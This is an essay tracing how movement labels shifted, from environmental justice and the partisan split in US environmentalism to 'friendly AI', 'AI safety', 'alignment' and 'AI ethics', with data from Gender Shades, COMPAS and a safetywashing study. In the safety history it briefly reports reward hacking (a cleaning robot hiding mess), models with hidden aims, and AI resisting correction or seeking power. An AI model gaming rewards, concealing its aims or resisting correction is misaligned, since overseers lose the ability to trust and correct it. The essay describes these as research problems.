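In *The rise of the environmental justice paradigm*, the sociologist Dorceta Taylor (2000) made the broader claim that environmental justice is a master frame, and argued that talk of injustice mobilises people effectively. The civil rights movement had already given many Americans an account of discrimination and a set of remedies, along with churches and organisations that knew how to protest. People with no interest in wilderness could use all of this to oppose an incinerator. In an earlier article, *American Environmentalism*, Taylor noted that working-class white people and some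 middle-class activists whom the main movement had left out also developed their own agendas, so race was only part of the division.

### The letters to the Group of Ten

In early 1990, activists sent two letters to the large environmental organisations. In one, a tenants' group from New Orleans and its allies condemned the movement's "whiteness", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*. The SouthWest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, New Mexico, sent the better-known letter in March. About 100 people signed it, including church leaders, union organisers and academics. It went to ten national organisations known as the Group of Ten, including the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society and the Wilderness Society.

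The signatories wrote that the Group of Ten environmental organisations often claimed to represent them while helping to disrupt their communities. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument that included 13,000 acres of the Acoma people's ancestral land. Audubon and others opposed sheep grazing by a Chicano business in one of the poorest parts of the country. The Group of Ten took money from companies such as Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management, and had few people of colour in senior positions. The signatories told the organisations to stop operating in communities of colour within 60 days, until leaders from those communities made up 35–40% of their staff.

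Some of these complaints were conflicts over land, like the fight over Hetch Hetchy, and no definition of "the environment" would have settled them. But Richard Moore, who directed the Albuquerque group, also complained about the word itself. He told High Country News, a magazine about the American West, that Earth Day's organisers had turned him down when he asked to take part, because they thought polluted groundwater, uranium mining and the smell of sewage plants weren't relevant. Moore defined the environment as "where we work, live and play". In 1970, towns had used Earth Day to raise whatever local complaints they had, so on his account the concept had narrowed as the movement became more professional.

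The letter at first irritated Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's director, but he then used it to push for changes he already wanted. One of his board members had complained that Fischer was trying to turn a conservation group into "a social welfare organization".

The activists may not have wanted a place under the environmental umbrella. In their letter, they wrote of creating "a global environmental movement that protects us all". But according to a later reply in High Country News' *Letter of intent*, people of colour had invited environmentalists into a wider struggle for economic, social and environmental justice, and had not been asking to join the environmentalists' agenda. Melosi notes that some advocates disowned American environmentalism altogether and placed themselves in the civil rights tradition.

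### The summit and its principles

In October 1991, about 650 people met in Washington, D.C., for the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit. Fischer and the director of the Natural Resources Defense Council faced three hours of criticism on stage and then had three minutes to reply.

The delegates adopted 17 principles of environmental justice. These include the right to take part in decisions as equal partners, and workers' right to a safe job without the threat of unemployment, which recalls Black Lake. They also include opposition to military occupation and to the destructive operations of multinational companies. The sociologist Robert Bullard, who helped found the academic study of environmental justice, thought the summit was probably the most important event in the movement's history. He writes in *Environmental Justice in the 21st Century* that the meeting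 extended a campaign against toxic waste to public health, housing, transport, land use and worker safety. Environmental justice was becoming an umbrella label too, and its advocates faced the same choice about how much it should cover.

### The order of 1994 and its end in 2025

In 1987, the church commission had asked for a presidential order that would make federal agencies consider how their policies affected racial and ethnic communities. President Clinton signed Executive Order 12898 on 11 February 1994. It required each agency to make environmental justice part of its mission and to identify and address "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of its programmes on the health or environment of minority and low-income people. Agencies had to write strategies, collect better data and give the public more say. The order also set up an interagency working group.

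The order gave the label a permanent place in the federal bureaucracy but gave residents little they could enforce. It created no right to sue, and Chowkwanyun reports that plaintiffs have generally struggled to get courts to hear claims based on it. Civil rights law did not help much either, because courts required proof that officials meant to discriminate, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private citizens could not sue over rules that merely had unequal effects. People could still complain to the EPA, but between 1993 and 2014 it rejected or dismissed 236 civil rights complaints, resolved or referred 27 and accepted 14 for investigation. Activists had better prospects in the states, many of which passed their own laws.

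The order lasted almost 31 years, through the presidency of George W. Bush and Donald Trump's first term. Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025, in an order titled "Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity". The text in the Federal Register (2025) lists the revoked order beside one on diversity in the federal workforce. Trump had revoked two later orders on environmental justice the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders*. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* records an instruction to eliminate "environmental justice" offices and positions as far as the law allowed.

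The administration thus treated environmental justice as a diversity programme. The link with civil rights had helped the movement recruit, but it later exposed the label to a campaign against diversity policies. A blander name might have protected a few offices, but probably not the policy, since the same administration began weakening pollution rules that did not mention race. The movement's greater weakness was that it relied on an executive order, which any president can cancel, whereas the campaigners of 1970 had won statutes. By 1994, Congress had almost stopped passing major environmental laws.

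### When Republicans and Democrats parted

In a 2024 report for AI Impacts, a research group that mainly studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger examined why environmentalism became partisan. He wanted to know how other movements, including AI safety, could avoid becoming partisan too.

Heninger's first finding is that the divide is unusually large. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* cites a 2023 Pew survey about 21 possible priorities for the president and Congress. The gap between the parties was widest on protecting the environment, at 47 percentage points, followed by climate change at 46. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 rich countries, the left and right differed on climate almost twice as much in the United States as in any other country, and in seven countries they did not differ significantly. France and South Korea have bitter party politics but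 almost no division on climate.

The divide is also fairly recent. In the late 1970s, Democrats were about ten points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. Agreement then rose in both parties, faster among Republicans, and by 1990 it was above 70% in each. Over the next two decades, Democratic support hardly changed, while Republican support fell steeply. On similar questions from Gallup, the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

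Heninger dates the split to the 1990s, a decade after Ronald Reagan had committed his party to smaller government. Reagan praised the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Heninger reasons that a belief in small government cannot by itself explain why Republicans turned against environmentalism. The comparison with other countries only partly supports this, because it rules out causes that the United States shares with France and South Korea but not those peculiar to the United States, such as its campaign finance or its oil-producing Republican states. Support for government spending in general also fell in the early 1990s, which may explain some of the change.

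### Alliances and widening agendas

Heninger blames the division on choices people made. In the 1980s, climate scientists and environmentalists worked closely with Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, who held hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the hot, dry summer of 1988, environmental groups made climate change one of their main causes. Climate change became a new umbrella because people who wanted to save forests, conserve energy or clean the air could all present their work as a way to cut carbon dioxide. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator, said that energy conservation should "ride the global warming issue" because conserving energy would be worthwhile even if the theory of global warming was wrong.

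In 1993, President Clinton and Vice President Gore proposed a tax on energy. It was very unpopular, and Republicans campaigned against it in 1994, when they won the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years. In 1997, the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. The administration signed such a treaty anyway, the Kyoto Protocol, but never submitted it to the Senate for approval.

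AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* argues that the movement's main mistake during these years was failing to seek Republican allies. Heninger also criticises "mission creep", in which environmental groups adopted their allies' positions on unrelated subjects. He points out that more people agree with a group about the environment alone than about all of the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

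The evidence for this causal account is much thinner than the polling. *A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Heninger says a good deal about Gore and Clinton but very little about what environmental organisations did. The reviewer found hardly any evidence that congressional Republicans were open to an alliance, and doubted that activists could have produced a Republican equivalent of Al Gore. Another problem for the theory is that neither Gore's early hearings nor the Sierra Club's 1984 endorsement of Walter Mondale, a Democrat, for president divided voters at the time. Republican support for environmental spending rose for the rest of that decade.

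The timing is a problem for the view that mission creep caused the split. Heninger concedes that it is unclear how closely environmental groups were associated with social justice when the split began. The Sierra Club started a small environmental justice initiative in 1992, the year Fischer left, and nearly two decades later the programme had 12 organisers. Few Republican voters in the mid-1990s had probably heard of it.

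### The part that industry played

The reviewer instead suggests that environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had irreconcilable interests, and that the conflict broke out in the 1990s because politicians had begun to propose measures that would seriously cut the companies' profits. Smog controls had made cars and power stations more expensive, but a serious climate policy threatened sales of coal and oil.

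Heninger supplies much of the evidence for this view and calls the industry's choices "more blameworthy" than the environmentalists'. In 1989, fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it closed in 2001. Conservative think tanks accepted industry money and published work that cast doubt on climate science. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap counted these publications and the scientists who testified in Congress. They found that after Republicans won Congress in 1994, committees called about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists, although sceptics were a small minority in the field.

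This account also has a timing problem. Until 1996, sceptical publications were few and came mostly from one think tank, the Marshall Institute, but Republican voters had begun to change their minds several years earlier. Heninger isn't sure whether the think tanks led Republican politicians or followed them. The campaign fits the later widening of the gap better than its beginning, which was more likely caused by the energy tax and the general turn against government spending. Still, what the companies and think tanks did is on record, while there is very little evidence that environmentalists turned away willing Republicans. On present evidence, organised opposition explains more of the split than the movement's alliances do, and widening agendas explain the least.

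### Too narrow or too wide

The charge that environmentalism was too narrow has better evidence. People the movement left out said so at the time and gave examples, and the Sierra Club's director accepted that the charges applied to his organisation. Earlier, in 1970s Detroit, a Black car worker had asked why his union was worried about clean air in Escanaba, a distant holiday town, when his own neighbourhood had rats, lead poisoning and piles of garbage. Union staff thought such critics might become keen environmentalists if the union took up those hazards.

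The large groups were thriving in 1990, the year of the letters, so it is harder to show that being narrow weakened them. That narrowness mainly harmed the communities they ignored. In an analysis of 50 environmental justice coalitions that Chowkwanyun describes, the coalitions won more often when prominent national organisations spoke up for them, though those organisations may have preferred campaigns that already looked likely to succeed.

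The warning about taking on too broad an agenda applies more strongly to recent years. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that the Sierra Club had lost a lot of money and many supporters after it took up racial and economic justice, gender equity and the defence of democracy. Earth Island Journal's *Growing Pains* (2025) called the article a "hit piece" and defended an inclusive movement. The club had grown quickly during Trump's first term, when alarmed donors joined, so it would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway.

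The two lessons conflict less than they seem to. Lead paint and uranium waste are environmental problems by any ordinary definition, so a group that takes them up is extending its existing purpose to new people. Heninger objects to taking positions on unrelated subjects, and he too tells the AI safety movement to seek support from as varied a set of people as possible. But in practice, new members want a say in what the group stands for. The delegates of 1991 included both support for safe workplaces and opposition to military occupation in their 17 principles, and a Republican senator who could have voted for workplace safety would have had trouble endorsing the position on occupation.

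## From "friendly AI" to "AI safety" and "alignment"

The people who feared that AI might destroy humanity repeatedly renamed their work, whereas environmentalists mostly kept one name and argued over what it should cover. Since 2001 they have called it "friendly AI", "robust and beneficial AI", "AI safety" and "alignment", among other things. Most of the changes made it easier for outsiders to join, but the new names also came to mean things their first users had not intended.

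### "Friendly AI"

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist of AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superhuman AI safely. In April 2001 his message *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* announced a long paper on the subject to a mailing list for people who hoped technology would transform humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly" to mean benevolent. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), written for general readers, described an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity, unlike the machines in *The Matrix*.

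"Friendly AI" covered two problems: working out what a good AI should want, and building one that reliably wants it. On the first, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) points out that he didn't specify how much agreement would be enough.

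Few AI researchers joined. The institute's allies were mainly its online readers and a handful of academics, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The astronomer Martin Rees placed two well-known people who predicted runaway machine intelligence at or beyond "the visionary fringe". The word "friendly" probably didn't help, since it sounds childish. But the field also had hardly any experiments to show sceptics, and a more serious name would not have changed that.

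### The open letter of 2015

By 2014 the subject was becoming more respectable. Neural networks had been improving quickly for two years, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with existential risk, held a conference in Puerto Rico and, a few days later, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

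The signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned ending disease and poverty and avoiding "potential pitfalls", but not extinction or superintelligence. A longer document attached to the letter did discuss how people might lose control of very capable systems, as well as driverless cars, unemployment and computer security.

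*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the letter's signatories on 11 January. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Rees, DeepMind's three founders and the president of the main association of AI researchers. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, although both later argued that fears of superintelligent AI were overblown.

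Four days after that count, Musk gave $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's recommendations. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, he said he signed because "AI safety is important".

The phrase "robust and beneficial" was easy to accept because nobody wants AI to be fragile and harmful. For the same reason, readers couldn't tell from it what the organisers feared. It was also too clumsy to become the name of a profession.

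### "Safety" as accident prevention

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of real-world AI systems, and set out five research problems, using the example of a robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects: the robot may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
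- Reward hacking: if designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: it can't ask a person about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from limited feedback.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

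In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and his co-authors acknowledged the debate about superintelligence but thought researchers could discuss accidents more precisely without it. A machine-learning researcher could now publish on "AI safety" without having an opinion about extinction. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the paper as a landmark of 2016. That year, the Center for Human-Compatible AI also opened at Berkeley, and several large companies formed the Partnership on AI.

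The machine-learning researcher David Krueger, a long-time member of the community worried about existential risk, thinks the breadth of the term "AI safety" was deliberate. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that people adopted it around 2015 to make work on existential risk look legitimate by grouping it with work such as preventing self-driving car crashes. He considers the effort partly successful. Yarin Gal, who directed research alongside him at the British government's AI safety institute, used the label "AI safety" for himself but not "existential safety".

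Gal's choice of words shows that the broad name had room for an expert who might have avoided a field devoted to extinction, but no longer made clear that extinction was the main worry. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Krueger and Andrew Critch wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. They had a reason to stress this gap, since they were introducing their own agenda, but it was still odd because the field's founders had talked about little else. Krueger says that people popularised "existential safety" to fight the dilution of "safety", which had seemed useful a few years earlier.

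### "Alignment" and its several meanings

Meanwhile Yudkowsky's institute, which had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012, was looking for its own replacement for "Friendly AI". So was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both disliked Bostrom's term, "the control problem". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, traces "alignment" to a November 2014 essay in which Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem". MIRI's drafts changed from "Friendly" to "aligned" within about a month that autumn. MIRI staff remember Russell suggesting the word to them, though Russell has since said he did not coin it.

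MIRI avoided "control" because it suggested a fight with a machine that already had bad aims. It avoided "safety" because the word suggested an extra feature added at the end, whereas engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for keeping bridges up. "Alignment" presented good behaviour as part of building the system properly.

In December 2014, MIRI defined an aligned system as one that reliably pursued beneficial goals. By July 2016, it was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators". An AI that faithfully tracked protesters for a police force could meet the second definition but not the first.

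Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, defined the narrower meaning precisely. He called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano objected to defining alignment as any work that makes advanced AI turn out well, because this would include all useful AI ethics and even research that simply made systems more capable. Defenders of the wide definition replied that it was older, and that a narrow one might lead researchers to neglect useful methods that did not fit it.

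The two sides never settled this, but the word spread. Christiano renamed his blog "AI Alignment", a widely read newsletter took the name in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum opened that July. OpenAI and DeepMind soon used the term too. Russell moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and then to "control", the word he had once disliked. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* reports informal Twitter polls in which respondents split about evenly on whether "alignment" includes choosing good goals or covers only getting an AI to follow the goals it is given. Such polls reach whoever follows the person asking, so the disagreement was presumably among people with some interest in the subject.

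### Helpful and harmless chatbots

The biggest change in the meaning of "alignment" came with a product. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word in text from the internet. It could translate, summarise and answer questions, but it did not reliably follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" might type a few fruits with their French names and let GPT-3 continue the pattern.

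In 2022 OpenAI described a remedy. The company hired people to write good answers to sample requests and trained a model to imitate them. The same people then ranked several of the model's answers to each request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as a reward to train the first model further. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Researchers at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, had already proposed "helpful, honest and harmless" as a working definition of an aligned assistant.

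In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger recalls that the problems he had worked on for years went almost overnight from being seen as nonsense to being central to AI. Companies needed alignment to sell their models. But many researchers then used the word to mean getting a language model to do what we want, which is different from getting it to *want* to do what we want. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the skill, and a model that behaves well may have aims nobody has detected.

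He also objects that developers call a model "aligned" when they mean that it seems aligned to them, and that success with today's chatbots may not carry over to much more capable systems. Even perfect alignment would leave open whose intentions an AI should serve. He argues that all these confusions make the situation look better than it is. He has a stake in the older meaning, but "Friendly AI", though a bad name, did include the question of whose intentions count, and losing that question is a real loss.

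Researchers' feelings about the two words have changed too. One researcher told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. His 2021 thesis described "alignment" as the more popular term and more specific to existential risk. Now "alignment" can mean an ordinary job at a technology company, and "safety" is often shorthand for preventing extinction. One conversation can't show how common this attitude is, but the reversal fits the history of both words.

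Some people responded with names that nobody could mistake for product development. By March 2023, a post on MIRI's website (2023) described a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The name is hard to dilute because a business such as a bank is unlikely to adopt it. It is also too silly for a law or a university department, and it leaves out disasters that some people would survive. It has mostly remained a joke among people who already agree.

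### Who belongs to AI safety

Two studies describe the field that grew up under these names very differently. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its main ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly.

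They examined four of the community's activities: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. Money helped such networks grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded many of the community's organisations, researchers and media projects. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community carried on.

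Ahmed and colleagues conclude that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other, and that members now working in companies, universities and policy organisations will continue to influence the debate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that existential risk researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

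In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety is much wider than existential risk. They worry that tying the field to that risk drives away researchers, misleads the public and turns people who doubt the risk against safety measures in general. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers.

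Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the kind of risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that makes a classifier unreliable. The second largest dealt with poor monitoring of AI systems, including the difficulty of seeing how they reach decisions. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", included work on machines that resist correction and the few papers that addressed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh therefore place AI safety in the tradition of aviation safety and other engineering fields.

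Their method partly determined this result. They searched for papers on AI or machine learning that used any word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". A paper on making an image classifier robust to bad data could qualify without using the term "AI safety", as long as it gave a need for safe AI as a motive. The review also left out web forums and most unpublished papers, where much of the work on existential risk appears, and the search ended in November 2023. Ahmed and colleagues looked where people worried about existential risk gather, so they naturally found a close community. Both studies can be right, because a fairly small network did much to organise people under the name "AI safety" and a much larger body of engineering research also fits it.

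*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the simplest view, that "AI safety" should cover any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On this definition, research on bias and privacy is safety research. But many people who do that research call it AI ethics and don't want to join the AI safety field.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the term by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how green they are. One of his examples was a company that set out to train AI to use every piece of software in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Beware safety washing* questioned the comparison, arguing that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to prove that a company's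 approach is wrong.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether a model's score on a safety test reveals anything beyond how capable the model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Their capability score was the single combination of these results that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking by safety. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative one would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

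| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer ("alignment") | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
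| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%. By that standard, several safety tests are close to being capability tests, so a company could train a larger model, change nothing else and announce progress on safety. Tests of bias, a subject usually associated with AI ethics, mostly correlated less with capabilities than tests of alignment did. Ren and colleagues also list the possible objection that alignment research reduces human values to preferences about summaries, computer code and other office work, and so becomes "business alignment". But they count this among the intuitive arguments, for and against, that they consider unreliable without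 measurements.

The study shows that safetywashing would be easy, not that companies do it on purpose. Its closest example of a real case is Google DeepMind, which it criticizes for reporting scores on bias questions as a safety result when the test's creators had included those questions only for comparison. A high correlation doesn't make a property worthless, because a model that knows more may mislead people less. The 26 models also ranged from tiny to very large, which tends to raise such correlations. The same tests might reveal more about safety among today's leading models, which are closer in ability.

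### Whether milder names hid the disagreement

The 2015 letter is the best evidence that mild wording won acceptance by hiding a dispute. LeCun and Yudkowsky could both sign it because signing did not require taking a position on whether superintelligent AI might kill everyone. Krueger's account of "AI safety" suggests that at least some people welcomed such vagueness as a strategy, though he is describing other people's motives years later.

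The organisers did not quite hide their fears. *Superintelligence* had been in bookshops for months, Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed under their own names, and the attached document raised the risk of losing control of AI, so a professor who signed could easily have found out about those fears. The wording let people postpone arguing about them, much as Béland and Cox would expect of an ambiguous idea with skilled promoters.

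Other developments also helped the new names spread. Burden and colleagues credit Bostrom's book and the rapid progress of neural networks with drawing talent and money to the field after 2014, and Musk's $10 million arrived in the same month as the letter. The term "alignment" had been available for six years before GPT-3 gave most AI researchers a practical use for it. "Friendly AI" might have done better under these conditions, though Facebook's head of AI seems unlikely to have signed a letter in favour of it.

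The postponed argument resumed in 2023, when new open letters called for a pause in AI development and warned of extinction. Those who signed in 2015 had committed only to research, so LeCun could refuse to support a pause without contradicting what he had signed.

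## "AI ethics" and "responsible AI" in universities and companies

While researchers worried about future AI were trying out the labels "friendly", "safe" and "aligned", others were studying software that courts, banks and police forces already used, and called their subject "fairness, accountability and transparency". Between 2016 and 2019, companies and governments adopted much of this vocabulary, usually under broader names such as "AI ethics", "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI", but by 2020 some of the researchers wanted different terms.

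### From FAT* to FAccT

Researchers began holding workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in 2014. In February 2018 they held a full conference, FAT* (now ACM FAccT), at New York University's law school. The organizers expected more than 450 people from computer science, statistics, law and the social sciences. Google and Facebook were among the funders.

The best-known paper from that meeting began as a master's thesis at MIT. Joy Buolamwini started the project in 2016 after her own struggles with face-detection software, according to Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Light-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing set of test photographs and 86% of another. The two researchers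 therefore collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared the programs' error rates for four groups:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
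| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column would not have known how badly the programs did on darker-skinned women. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits. All three programs still did worst on darker-skinned women.

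*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported a second test from August 2018. The three companies named in the first study had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first study, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for this group. The difference suggests that publicly naming companies made them act, but Amazon and Kairos may have improved too, since nobody had tested them in 2017.

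The FAT* conference renamed itself FAccT in early 2020, though the name still stands for fairness, accountability and transparency. ACM FAccT says the change was for "greater inclusion", presumably because "fat" is also an insult. The first call for papers under the new name, ACM FAccT's *CFP*, invited critical work on the field's own assumptions and mentioned a worldwide reckoning with racism.

Fairness, accountability and transparency did not get equal attention at the FAccT conference. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, classified 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021. Fairness came up in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between social groups. Most of the accountability papers proposed auditing tools or industry standards, so "accountability" largely meant that companies would check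 themselves, and few papers dealt with regulation.

Laufer and colleagues also sent a survey to 918 of the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers. Only 60 answered, and they may have been unusually keen or dissatisfied. Some wanted more research on power and capitalism. Others wanted to add "safety" to the conference's values, so at least a few people in this field did not see "safety" as a rival field's word.

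### The principles of 2016 to 2019

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. Its co-founder Suleyman (2016) wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* of finding best practices for difficult ethical issues. A day later, Conn (2016) covered the news for the Future of Life Institute, which worries about extinction, under the title *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*. Both sides could see the organisation as theirs. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human-rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*.

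Companies then published AI principles. Microsoft released a list in January 2018 that started with fairness. Google released its own that June, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Governments preferred the label "trustworthy". The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination. Christiaens's *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* describes the guidelines as an attempt to find common ground among industry, ethicists and regulators. A month after the guidelines came out, 42 countries adopted principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development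 (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a version of the principles that June.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The collection also included documents from OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute, Amnesty International and a global federation of trade unions. More than half of the documents mentioned each of five principles:

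- transparency (73 documents)
- justice and fairness (68)
- avoiding harm (60)
- responsibility (60)
- privacy (47)

Solidarity, which mostly meant protecting workers from the effects of AI on jobs, appeared in only six, and no principle appeared in all 84.

Some of the agreement came from how Jobin and colleagues counted. They put bias, equality, diversity, accessibility and the right to challenge a decision under "justice and fairness", so two documents could count as agreeing without sharing any demand. They knew this, and found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Companies mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. For transparency, data-protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Many documents called for "responsible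 AI", but few defined responsibility, and different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or industry.

### What "fairness" requires

People who favour fairness can disagree widely about what it requires, as a dispute over a program used in American courts shows. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They found that among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of a new offence whatever the defendant's race.

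Both sides could be right. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and in each group 80% of those it flags do reoffend, so the program is fair by the company's standard. But it has wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 20%, and 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%, so it is unfair by the journalists' standard.

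Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Jon Kleinberg and other researchers proved that an imperfect program cannot meet the company's standard and also have the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate in each group, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate. Somebody has to choose between the standards, and the principle that AI should be fair doesn't determine which one.

Some campaigners rejected both standards. When California was considering wider use of such programs in 2018, a coalition that included Black Lives Matter and prison abolitionists argued that no adjustment could make them fair, because they learn from records of biased policing. To the coalition, fairness meant not using the programs at all. *Gender Shades* raises a similar problem, because facial analysis that works better on darker-skinned women may also be more useful to police who want to watch them.

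### The charge of ethics washing

In a 2018 essay, the technology-policy researcher Ben Wagner argued that companies were using ethics to escape regulation. A company that feared a law could offer a voluntary code instead and choose the principles that suited it. Wagner proposed minimum tests for such codes, including independent outside oversight, which most company principles of the time lacked, and a clear account of how the code relates to existing law and human rights.

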